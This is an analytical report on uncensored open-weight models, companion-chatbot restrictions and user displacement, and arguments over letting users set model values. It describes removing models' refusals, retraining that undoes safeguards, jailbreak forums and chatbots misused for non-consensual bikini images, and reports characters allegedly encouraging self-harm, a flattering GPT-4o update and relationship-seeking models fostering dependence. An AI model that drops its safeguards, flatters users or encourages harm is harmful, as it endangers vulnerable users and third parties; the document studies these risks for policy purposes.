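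The comparison with a search engine is the weakest of these, because a search engine returns a page somebody else wrote, while a model can adapt its answer to the user, fix what goes wrong and offer encouragement. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, found the encouragement especially worrying and described altered models with a "bubbly persona" that praised the idea of building a bomb. Removing the refusals had left the cheerful, agreeable manner in place, which could be dangerous for someone with no other company.

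Weidmann's point about power is harder to dismiss. Hunter himself says that the police may use altered models to simulate attacks, and security companies use them to study criminals. If these uses are legitimate, it is fair to ask why a novelist or an independent researcher should have to go without such models. Some makers also have narrower aims. Lin and colleagues found 390 models whose descriptions mention medical advice or anatomy, and an overcautious model can be useless to a nurse on these subjects.

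But these reasons support removing particular refusals for particular people, while a public upload removes nearly all of them for everyone, including refusals the nurse and the novelist would have wanted to keep. Sokhansanj suggests that fewer people might feel they need a fully uncensored model if models adapted more flexibly to personal or community values. That seems plausible for people whose complaint is about a poem or a love scene, but people who want help with fraud would still want an uncensored model.

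Uncensored models are also made for commercial use. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many models, commissioned one from a well-known hobbyist producer. Community members then made 73 copies of it, so the owner soon lost control of even a commercial release.

### What defences can do now

A developer who regrets releasing a closed model can withdraw it, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI also released in 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

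Most of the usual safeguards also fail once users have the parameters. A filter around the model works only if the user chooses to run it. Developers can train a model to refuse, or try to remove dangerous knowledge from it, but Bengio and colleagues report that a little further training can restore that knowledge. Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can realistically aim to make such retraining slow and expensive enough that fewer people bother.

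The most promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A model that never learned how to make a biological weapon can't explain how to make one, even after someone removes its refusals. Several experiments have reduced models' knowledge of such subjects, and the reductions held up fairly well against tampering. In one, the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, didn't work, so the results evidently depend on the details of the method.

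This approach suits whole fields of technical knowledge. It doesn't durably prevent toxic language or protect a model's tendency to refuse, and it probably can't do much about cruelty in a character. A model has to know what a bully sounds like to write a decent school story, and anyone who alters the model can then use that knowledge to generate abuse outside of fiction. The approach is also hard to apply to hacking, because defenders of computer systems need much the same knowledge as attackers.

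Developers can also release a model in stages, first offering it through their own service, watching how people use it, and publishing the parameters only if nothing alarming turns up. This lets them change their minds before publication, which they can't undo. They still can't predict everything people will do with an altered version, so Casper and colleagues also want developers to test their models after deliberately tampering with them.

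Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that continues, open-weight models will match today's best closed models within about a year, and soon afterwards someone will probably upload a version that doesn't refuse. Hosting sites could restrict access to the worst of these models, but Weidmann is already working to keep his tool available if they do.

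## What happens when platforms tighten or close

*Displacement* means users moving to a less restricted service or model after restrictions tighten. Users of a character platform can do this when the company tightens its filters, excludes an age group or shuts down. Likewise, if Hugging Face restricted uncensored models, some people would look for them on another site. Opponents of a restriction often warn of displacement, because a teenager who leaves a filtered site for an unfiltered one may be in more danger than before.

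Users can also accept the new rules, find a way around them or stop chatting, and none of these is displacement. Some people move only part of the time. In Reddit discussions of Character.AI's filter, a few contented users said they switched to another service when they wanted a more explicit chat.

### How to tell whether users have moved

The best evidence that users have moved would be finding the same people on another service. Researchers can sometimes match accounts, but people change their usernames, and someone who runs a model at home leaves no public trace. Traffic before and after a restriction is easier to measure, but a visit count doesn't show where the visitors came from, and a rival can also grow because it has a better model or a new advertisement. Users' announcements that they are leaving are the weakest evidence, since many who make them stay and others leave without saying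 so.

Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, shows that the share of posts about moving between sites can fall even as activity on the new site grows. He studied Voat, a site similar to Reddit with looser rules, around the time of several Reddit bans. Reddit banned FatPeopleHate, a forum for mocking fat people, in June 2015. The matching community on Voat had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after it. The share that discussed moving between sites fell from 3.8 to 0.6 per cent. The number of such posts must have risen from about 7 to about 260, but other conversation grew much faster. The share alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of interest in moving.

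Counting such posts automatically is also unreliable. Only about a fifth of the posts that Ahmed's software flagged as talk of moving really were.

When Reddit closed GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, in September 2018, activity in the matching Voat community rose almost tenfold. Voat also had its largest single day of registrations since 2015, according to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025). Many of the new members probably came from Reddit, but neither figure shows what share of the banned forum's members moved.

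### Character.AI, from filters to bankruptcy

Character.AI's users protested for years against filters that restricted what characters could say. From 2024, the public debate was mainly about who should be allowed to talk to the characters.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and its financial backer, Google, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide that year after months of intimate conversations with the platform's characters. Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026) recounts Garcia's argument that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform caused his death. Other lawsuits followed.

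Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as calling its measures "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its competitors'.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.ai in January 2026. Oberoi reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026) that the state has since released passages it had blacked out in the original complaint. The passages describe chats from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. According to the complaint, some of the users were children, but it doesn't give their ages. Oberoi tried to get similar replies from the site in October 2026 and couldn't. That is mildly encouraging, but one journalist's test can't show that the problem is gone.

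None of these claims has become a court finding.

| Claim | Who makes it | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The platform caused Sewell Setzer's death | Megan Garcia | Settled, then dismissed in October 2026 |
| Characters encouraged starvation and self-harm | Kentucky | Undecided |
| The company used children's disclosures to improve its model and concealed this | Kentucky | Undecided |
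| The chatbot service appears to break state consumer laws | 42 attorneys general | Undecided |

The dates and the claim about children's disclosures come from *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). Because of the settlement, no jury will decide how much the characters contributed to Setzer's death.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a business keep running while a court supervises its debts and any sale. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The $24.7 million in cash from the winning bid would cover about three months of those losses.

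The published figures don't show that the ban on teenage chat drove away the customers and caused the company to fail. Running models for millions of people is expensive whatever their age, and the unchanged figure of 20 million monthly users is too doubtful to show whether anyone left because of the ban.

Wei and colleagues' list also can't show whether JanitorAI, a rival site, gained any of Character.AI's teenage users, because it has no counts from before November 2025.

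### What the buyer gets

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the December auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney is paying another $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.AI's technology. Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. The judge let that bid stand on condition that its backer be named, and Harrison Dupré identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

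The dispute is mostly about the chats. In *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General explains why 42 attorneys general objected in November. The records for more than 21 million American accounts include sexual conversations and confessions to characters posing as therapists. The company links these records to users' internet addresses and, for users it has flagged, to risk scores. Character.AI had promised in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The terms proposed at the time would not have required the buyer to follow that policy or delete a user's data on request.

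Character.AI answered some of this on 2 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies selling the data to a data buyer and says users' information is moving so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also says no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer.

That is a real concession, but it protects only the minors the company can identify. The company could still transfer the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. Deleting chats also doesn't remove what a model learned from them, and the models are part of the sale. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone has checked how the company built its models. He points to a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, had the owner of a children's diet app destroy models built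 from data on under-13s. The bankruptcy court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

The transfer may be the best available outcome for an adult who has spent years with a companion on the site. If the platform closed instead, that user would have to rebuild the companion elsewhere.

### Where the jailbreak forum's members went

On 18 December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 users. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that members had no warning. The notice on the page cited Reddit's Rule 8, which usually covers interference with normal use of the site.

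Around the same time, WIRED was investigating people who used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures without the women's consent. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises the findings. In one Reddit thread, a user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and someone did. After WIRED alerted Reddit, its staff removed the request and the image, and a spokesperson said Reddit had also banned the forum where the discussion took place.

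Mwende doesn't name that forum, though the timing fits r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Even if it was the same one, the images may not have been the reason for the ban, since the notice cited Rule 8 rather than Reddit's separate rule against non-consensual intimate media. Closing the forum didn't fix the chatbots, since WIRED could still produce such images in limited tests.

PiunikaWeb reported that displaced members were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. The article appeared within hours of the ban and gives no figures, so it shows only that some people moved. Many of them may already have belonged to those servers, because jailbreak writers had been using both sites for years. Regular members probably knew where to go next, but a curious newcomer who would have found the forum through a search may not have looked further.

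X changed its terms, effective 15 January 2026, to forbid attempts to override its safety controls with a prompt. Users who break this rule can lose their accounts. Unlike a forum ban, which affects where people share jailbreaks, the rule covers what they do with the model.

### When the companion changes overnight

The best-studied restriction on AI companions happened at Replika. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had returned users' advances the day before now responded with "let's change the subject".

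For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts made on Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, because people were posting more overall. The share of negative posts grew by about 11 percentage points but hardly changed over the same weeks of 2022, so a seasonal explanation is unlikely. Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

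The researchers also asked 120 users how they would feel if various things they were fond of ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for a Replika companion and 75 for a pet. Every other item, including a favourite app, car and game character, scored lower. These users came from Replika's own forums, so they were probably more attached than most.

Grief of this kind doesn't follow every update. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison between the Replika change and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. Users objected to both changes, but the Replika posts showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. With both products, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express distress.

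On 24 March, Replika allowed people who had joined before 1 February to return to the earlier version. New users stayed under the restriction. This let existing relationships continue and limited new ones of the same kind, but it could protect minors with older accounts only if the age checks worked.

De Freitas and colleagues measured what people felt, and their study is good evidence that a sudden restriction can hurt users. They didn't follow users to other services, so the study doesn't show how many left.

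### China's new rules

Chinese users went through a much larger disruption in 2026. On 10 April, five state agencies issued rules for human-like AI companions that took effect on 15 July. The rules forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors. Providers must also give notice before closing a service and offer a way to complain.

Several large companies went further than these rules plainly required. Tencent's Yuanbao, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen withdrew user-made characters altogether between late June and mid-July. Dedicated companion apps such as Maoxiang and Xingye stayed open with new limits. In its mode for minors, for example, Xingye asked for a guardian's details and restricted access between 10 pm and 6 am. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) caution in *When AI Companions Disappear* that the timing doesn't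 prove the rules caused each withdrawal. Users suspected that some companies also wanted to save money.

Yuan and colleagues read 89 posts on the social network RedNote about the closures, along with more than 3,400 comments and replies. They found that some users moved their persona texts and chat histories to other companion apps, connected directly to a developer's model, or rebuilt a companion on their own computers. Users also shared instructions so that less technical people could do the same.

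Moving the text to a new platform didn't necessarily bring back the companion. One user felt that the character there was someone else. Some users kept their old accounts in case the original returned, while others stopped paying and started again with a new character.

Some users moved to another regulated service, contrary to the usual picture of users fleeing to unregulated sites. Doubao's notice suggested Maoxiang to people who wanted to create new characters, and Maoxiang operates under the same national rules, with reminders after two hours of use. Users who went there may have had more safeguards for companionship than before, while those who rebuilt the character at home had almost none. The study can't establish which was more common, and people who quietly gave up their companions had little reason to post about it.

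### The law in December 2026

American law mostly regulates how companies run companion chatbots and leaves adults free to use them. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI when they might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York has required disclosures and a procedure for suicidal users since November 2025.

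Several more state laws on chatbot safety take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). The attorneys general say the Character.AI sale could violate these laws. The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children. In the orders, the FTC didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

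Chinese companies can't offer teenagers a virtual boyfriend, but Californian companies can if they give the required warnings and keep the chatbot from becoming sexually explicit. California's approach gives users less reason to leave, but relies more on lonely teenagers taking the warnings seriously.

### Does restriction make users less safe?

Displacement can be real without making a restriction harmful overall. The result depends on how many people move, how dangerous their destination is, and how much safer everyone else becomes. Suppose each user's risk before the restriction is 1. Let *d* be the share who move, *r* the risk where they go, and *s* the remaining risk for everyone else. The restriction reduces total harm if:

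(1 − *d*) × *s* + *d* × *r* < 1

If a ban ends the risk for everyone who doesn't move, *s* is 0. The ban would then do more harm than good only if more than half of the users moved to a destination twice as dangerous, or more than a fifth moved to one five times as dangerous. A stricter filter usually leaves some risk for those who stay. If it halves that risk and the destination is twice as dangerous, the threshold falls to a third.

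Nobody seems to have measured *d* for Character.AI, Replika or r/ChatGPTJailbreak, but there is some evidence about *r*. Character.AI was among the safer platforms in Wei and colleagues' tests, so a user who left for another site on their list would probably have found a less safe one. The worst platform's rate of unsafe answers was about twice the best platform's, so by that measure switching would roughly double the risk at most. A user who switched to a general-purpose chatbot would usually get fewer unsafe answers.

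These tests miss the harm a companion can do by agreeing with everything. They also miss the harm a ban can do, such as the distress among Replika users or the loss of comfort for some people.

Earlier research on Reddit gives some support to the idea that the time, money or trouble of moving keeps many people from following a community to a new site. Ahmed summarises a study of The_Donald and Incels, communities that set up their own websites after leaving Reddit. Participation fell, but some of the content became more extreme. Part of that change could come from moderate members dropping out, which would raise the average even if no individual became more extreme. Another study he cites found that after Reddit's 2015 bans, many users left, and those who stayed used much less hate speech.

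Voat also remained much smaller than Reddit, which had 158 times as much activity across six large general-interest communities. This gap shows how little an alternative site could offer someone who wanted a large community, though it doesn't measure how many banned users moved.

Moving to another platform might be easier for a person with an AI companion than it was for a banned forum, because they can move without other users and, if they have the character as a file, take it with them. But the Chinese users' experience suggests that the copied companion may not feel like the same one. Someone attached to a particular character may search harder for a replacement and be less satisfied with what they find.

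### Minors and adults

Restricting minors' access to companions can be worthwhile even if some teenagers get around it. Many have no computer that can run a model and no easy way to pay for a service, and a parent may notice if they try. A 13-year-old who used Character.AI because it was popular at school may do something else when it stops working. The most determined or distressed teenagers are the most likely to move elsewhere, so a ban can help the majority and still fail the children who most need help. Before closing the chat, services could at least direct young users to a person who can help.

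There is much less evidence that Character.AI's ban made teenagers safer. Nobody has compared their sleep, mood or time online before and after November 2025, and the attorneys general still counted 2.1 million accounts registered to minors a year later. The accounts still in use may belong to teenagers who use what remains of the service, and teenagers who lied about their age may not have noticed any change. The alleged harms are serious, which is a good reason to act before better evidence arrives.

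Adults can move to another platform more easily, and they have a stronger claim to decide which risks to take. A blanket restriction on them therefore does more harm and probably protects fewer people. The Replika and Chinese cases both support giving adults notice, a usable copy of their chats and, where possible, continued access to their existing companion. These measures reduce the distress of a sudden change, and notice and a copy of the chats would also help people who decide to leave.

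Adults have no similar claim when they harm someone else. A man who wants a bikini picture of a colleague may find another forum or tool after Reddit closes the forum he was using. If he doesn't bother, she is better off, and his loss shouldn't count against the ban.

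## The argument for letting users set a model's values

Adults have a better claim than children to decide which risks to take with a chatbot, and some people extend this claim to the values the chatbot acts on. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a version of the idea as "user sovereignty", with the model as a "steerable container" for values. The argument has four premises:

1. Persona communities show what people want from AI.
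2. Those wants express values that people would stand by on reflection.
3. Meeting those wants harms nobody else.
4. Communities can hold the limits themselves.

If all four are true, developers should let users set a model's values, within wide bounds. If some are only partly true, the argument may still support a smaller freedom, such as letting adults choose a fictional character's values but not those of an agent that handles their email.

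### What role-players asked Google for

One user makes the case for role-play in *Feedback*, an undated post on Google's developer forum. The user runs stories on Google's Gemini through SillyTavern and says that tens of thousands of others do the same. They compare the hobby to *Red Dead Redemption 2*, a video game in which the player becomes the outlaw Arthur Morgan, and say that nobody calls players emotionally dependent for crying when he dies. "We don't need AI to be our friend," they write, explaining that they want a good storyteller.

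The post makes four requests of Google: to recognise role-play as a legitimate use, to keep improving the model's memory for characters, to consider a version tuned for creative writing, and to build filters that can distinguish a battle or a crime in a story from something genuinely harmful. Only the last request concerns guardrails, and it would leave Google in charge of them. Google could grant all four without giving users any right to set the model's values.

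It is also unclear how many people the writer speaks for. The largest figure in the post is the 700,000 subscribers to r/LocalLLaMA, but that Reddit forum is about running models at home, and many of its members presumably never role-play. The writer insists that "we" are gamers and not dependents, while many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI want the kind of attachment the writer disowns. Neither group includes people who only use a chatbot for work.

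A request to be allowed to set a model's values doesn't need majority support, just as a library can stock horror novels that most of its borrowers will never open. Persona communities show that some people want certain things from a model enough to spend their free time on them. That is a good reason to offer an option, but not to change the default for everyone else.

### From preferences to values

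People who accept the second premise trust users to know what they want. A creator may spend days testing and rewriting a character, which is more thought than most people give to choosing settings. Economists have often made a similar assumption. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a tradition that infers preferences from people's choices and treats satisfying those preferences as a stand-in for welfare. If users don't decide, a company has to assume that it understands its customers better than they do, and it has its own interests.

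Alignment researchers also often take the shortcut of relying heavily on preferences instead of defining values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) found this in most of the 94 papers they read on aligning AI with human values.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain what can go wrong. They discuss a common formula for the probability that someone chooses option *c*:

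P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × E[U(*c*)])

U is the option's utility, meaning how good it is for that person, and E[U] is the utility they expect. β measures how reliably they choose the better option. They choose at random when β is zero and almost always choose the best option when it is very high.

Suppose a user opens a jealous boyfriend character three times as often as a kind one. If β is 1, the formula gives the jealous character ln 3, or about 1.1, more units of utility. But the user might love the drama, be acting out of habit, or keep seeing that character on the front page. The same choices could even come from a user who picks what they dislike, because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem.

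Their deeper objection is that people form preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is only as good as the reasons behind it. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. For example, someone may come to prefer a chatbot's company because they have no other.

A model could aim for the user's considered values instead. This works when a preference depends on a mistake, such as the belief that a character misses the user overnight, but not when the values themselves have changed. Someone who valued a large circle of friends last year and now values time alone with an AI companion may have been equally well informed both times, and the model has no neutral way to choose between the two sets of values.

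Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A good assistant, for example, would admit when it is unsure what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and sometimes put the user's values ahead of their immediate request. Card writers could benefit from this approach, because a storyteller has a different role from an assistant, and a good storyteller can write a convincing villain.

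Users can also fairly reply that a persona text is better evidence of someone's values than a click. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. They also review evidence that people make sensible plans and then abandon them when an immediate reward is within reach. If a user writes on Sunday afternoon that the story must end at midnight, that instruction probably reflects their values better than the plea for one more scene they type at five past midnight.

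But people can write a persona text on impulse too. Kanwal and Tran also point out that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. A creator's loyalty to a character may therefore come partly from having made it.

### Chatting changes what people want

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. A gap also appeared among people who had originally chosen a stranger.

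The experiment is good evidence that a short conversation can change what people say they want, but weak evidence that AI is especially appealing. About two thirds of the participants had chosen the AI before talking to anyone, so most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again.

A longer study with OpenAI is more worrying. Its 981 participants were asked to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Shi and colleagues report that preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), which discusses the same study, describes the change among people assigned to non-personal topics as negligible.

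*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI's manner affects users. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of an open-weight model for five to ten minutes each weekday. The researchers altered the model's activations so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

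In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and their desire for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. A single conversation had no clear effect on that desire a month later. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less.

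A person in that position might write a persona text asking for even more warmth, partly because earlier chats made them want it. This weakens the second premise much more for companions than for dungeon masters. It doesn't show that developers should choose instead, because their defaults also shape what people want. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the warmth level that produced the most attachment. Participants gradually came to like the less warm versions more, so a user who can choose a less affectionate character might come to prefer it.

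### What a taste for villains reveals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people who rate a model's answers usually judge how good an answer is of its kind, such as how well it follows an instruction, rather than whether it is good overall. A user who prefers the crueller of two mafia boss personas is likewise judging it as a mafia boss.

The preference suggests that the user values suspense, or the freedom to imagine terrible things safely, and most people would defend those values on reflection. The second premise therefore holds for much dark fiction, but it supports giving users a model that can play a cruel man well, rather than one that acts cruelly outside the story. This difference is also a reason not to train a general assistant on role-players' choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that preferences learned in one context are unlikely to carry over to another, and a model that learned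 from romance plots that jealousy pleases people could give bad advice to someone with a jealous husband.

The defence is much weaker for characters who give advice about the user's real life, as the eating-disorder coaches do.

### Who else could get hurt

The best defence of the third premise is that an adult's private chat may never reach anyone else. Supporters deliberately leave out harm to the user because they think adults have the right to take risks with their own lives. The British trials give them some support. Four weeks with relationship-seeking AI neither measurably improved nor measurably harmed emotional or social health. People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with emotional health only 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics.

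However, an average can hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people, and ten supervised minutes a day are very different from seven hours alone. The case for letting adults decide is also weaker if the chatbot helped create the desire they are acting on. Warnings, easy ways to stop and characters that don't beg users to stay would address this without overruling anyone's choice of story.

Real people who appear as characters have a separate complaint, because they never agreed to take part. Fans can answer that people wrote stories about celebrities long before chatbots, and that nobody else sees a private story. This is a reasonable defence of a silly adventure with a pop star, but not of a public sexual character based on a classmate, since the creator has invited strangers to use her likeness and she may have to live with the results. People need at least a quick way to get such cards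 removed.

Users can also harm strangers with a customised model. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same lead researcher, gives the example of someone who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments and posts them in large numbers. Kirk and colleagues also worry that models which echo each user's opinions could divide society, even if no single conversation does noticeable damage.

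The misogynistic comments clearly harm others, and the user's sincere belief in them does not excuse them. The worry about division is more speculative. Kirk and colleagues base it largely on experience with social media, and newspapers can also confirm their readers' opinions. The worry is a better reason to measure the effect than to forbid a conservative or socialist chatbot.

### What parents and experts would allow teenagers

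The argument from adult freedom doesn't apply to minors, so someone else has to help set the limits. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight American parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology, after five pilot interviews. Participants read excerpts from 253 Character.AI conversations donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21.

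Twelve participants would accept romantic role-play for minors under certain conditions, and six rejected it altogether. (The published breakdown by group counts nine parents, but only eight took part, so the totals are safer to use.) Those who accepted it thought minors could practise awkward conversations without hurting anyone. The others worried that an agreeable partner teaches nothing about disagreement, or that secretive, flattering chats could make a child easier to groom.

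Participants strongly agreed that sexually explicit chat is wrong for all minors. Many thought crushes and flirting were fine at 12 or 13, while opinions on kissing ranged from allowing it at around 14 to forbidding it until 18. Participants also considered who was leading, and worried more about a character who turned a light-hearted chat physical than about a teenager who had asked for a romance.

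Parents tended to react to a single alarming message, while experts looked for a pattern over time. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs or bullying. Experts mostly wanted to reserve alerts for crises such as suicidal thoughts, because teenagers who expect their parents to read everything will stop confiding.

The participants suggested film-style age ratings, labels describing a character's age and values, and settings that each family could adjust. They would rather a character make an excuse and leave the scene than flatly refuse, which might send a curious teenager elsewhere. Yu and colleagues call the general approach "negotiated safety".

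This kind of personalisation gives most of the control to parents, which could be hard on a gay teenager in a disapproving family. The researchers acknowledge that conservative parents may see harm in a reply that experts consider supportive. They didn't interview any teenagers about these proposals, and their sample was small, self-selected and entirely American. The study is a good source of ideas for limits, but it doesn't establish how much say a 16-year-old should have.

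### What a community would have to show

The best argument for self-government is that community members know things a company's staff don't. Li describes a study in which people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from developers' rules, partly because of their groups' history. Experienced role-players may similarly see at once that a threat is part of the story.

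But knowledge isn't enough, since members of the eating-disorder groups also know their subject well. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that procedures for setting boundaries should be public, respect rights, be open to challenge, record dissent and allow decisions to be revised. A community would need to meet those standards and show that its norms work before those norms could replace a platform's rules.

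| What the community would have to show | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|
| Outsiders have a say | Someone depicted in a card can complain and get a decision |
| Members can challenge a rule | Published reasons, recorded objections and past changes |
| The rules reach the characters | Moderators can remove a card or restrict what the model says |
| The rules work | Independent testers find fewer harmful replies than before |

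AO3, the fan-fiction archive, comes closest to meeting all four conditions because fans both run the site and write its rules, though they only have to judge finished stories. The character forums fall far short of meeting all four.

Supporters of self-government could reply that many companies would fail too. Hosted characters gave unsafe answers to most of the harmful questions in Wei and colleagues' tests, and companies rarely publish the objections to their rules. This criticism is fair, but companies control the model and a court can hold them responsible for it. Volunteers lack the access and money to take over that job. Communities could still advise on rules, label characters and report failures, preferably for pay when a company profits from the work.

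### The case for the same limits for everyone

The opposing argument is that some outputs could do so much damage that no user's wish would justify them. A model usually can't tell an honest user from a liar, so liars could use any exception made for honest users. Developers should therefore set the same limits for everyone. Kirk and colleagues (2023) add that a system that keeps adapting to millions of people is hard to oversee, so some restrictions should stay the same for every user and through every update.

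This argument is convincing for instructions on building a bomb. It is much weaker for a jealous mafia boss character, because letting a dishonest user chat with him too does little harm. The argument therefore supports a short list of uniform limits and leaves most of a character's values open.

Giving all users a model with the same values also means that someone has to choose those values. Kirk and colleagues complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few paid raters, mostly in the United States, decide what counts as a good answer. In one project they cite, roughly 20 workers supplied 80 per cent of the data. Those figures date from 2023 or earlier, and companies have since consulted larger groups, but they still have to decide how to combine people's views.

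One classic answer, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to add up everyone's utilities, each with a weight *w*:

U(*x*) = *w*₁U₁(*x*) + *w*₂U₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙUₙ(*x*)

Suppose nine people each gain 1 unit from a filter that blocks gay romances, and one person loses 8. If everyone's gains and losses are weighted equally, the net gain is 1 and the filter stays. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that majority preferences can exclude people unjustly in this way. They add that the usual method of training on people's ratings amounts to a vote by rank, which ignores how strongly anyone feels. In such a vote, the tenth person's loss of 8 would count no more than anyone else's gain of 1.

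Standard training may also narrow what a model can express. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes tests in which models' answers were less varied after alignment training, and their spread was less like that of human answers. A single set of values also has drawbacks, mostly for people whose views the raters didn't share.

### Who draws the bounds

Research on pluralistic alignment offers a position between these two. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) includes models that people can steer towards a chosen perspective, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats adapting a model to one user's values as an example of this. Kirk and colleagues' 2023 framework adds limits in three tiers. OpenAI's levels of authority work in much the same way, since a lower tier cannot override a higher one.

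| Tier | Who decides | Example for a role-play app |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable restrictions | Lawmakers, with the model's developer applying the law | No working bomb instructions, even from a character who builds bombs |
| Optional restrictions and requirements | The model's developer or the company behind the app | No sexual role-play, or several views on a disputed political question |
| Tailored requirements | The user | A sarcastic lighthouse keeper |

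Kirk and colleagues would let users have a rude model but not a racist or extremist one. But they admit they haven't worked out which principles should decide what belongs in each tier, beyond content that is already illegal.

This is a serious gap. The law is a poor guide where it is unjust, as when China restricts a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty. Most arguments in the persona communities also concern things that are legal in many countries, including gore, obsessive boyfriend characters and companions who say they love the user. These would fall into the middle tier, so companies would keep making the decisions that users complain about most.

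A better procedure could make those decisions easier to accept. *Positive Alignment* sees public deliberation as a way to base a model's principles on more than the judgement of a small engineering team. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* asks for public reasons and a review when a model's outputs conflict with people's experience. It also requires payment for participants and materials in several languages. Li warns that without such help, people with more time and money may dominate the discussion.

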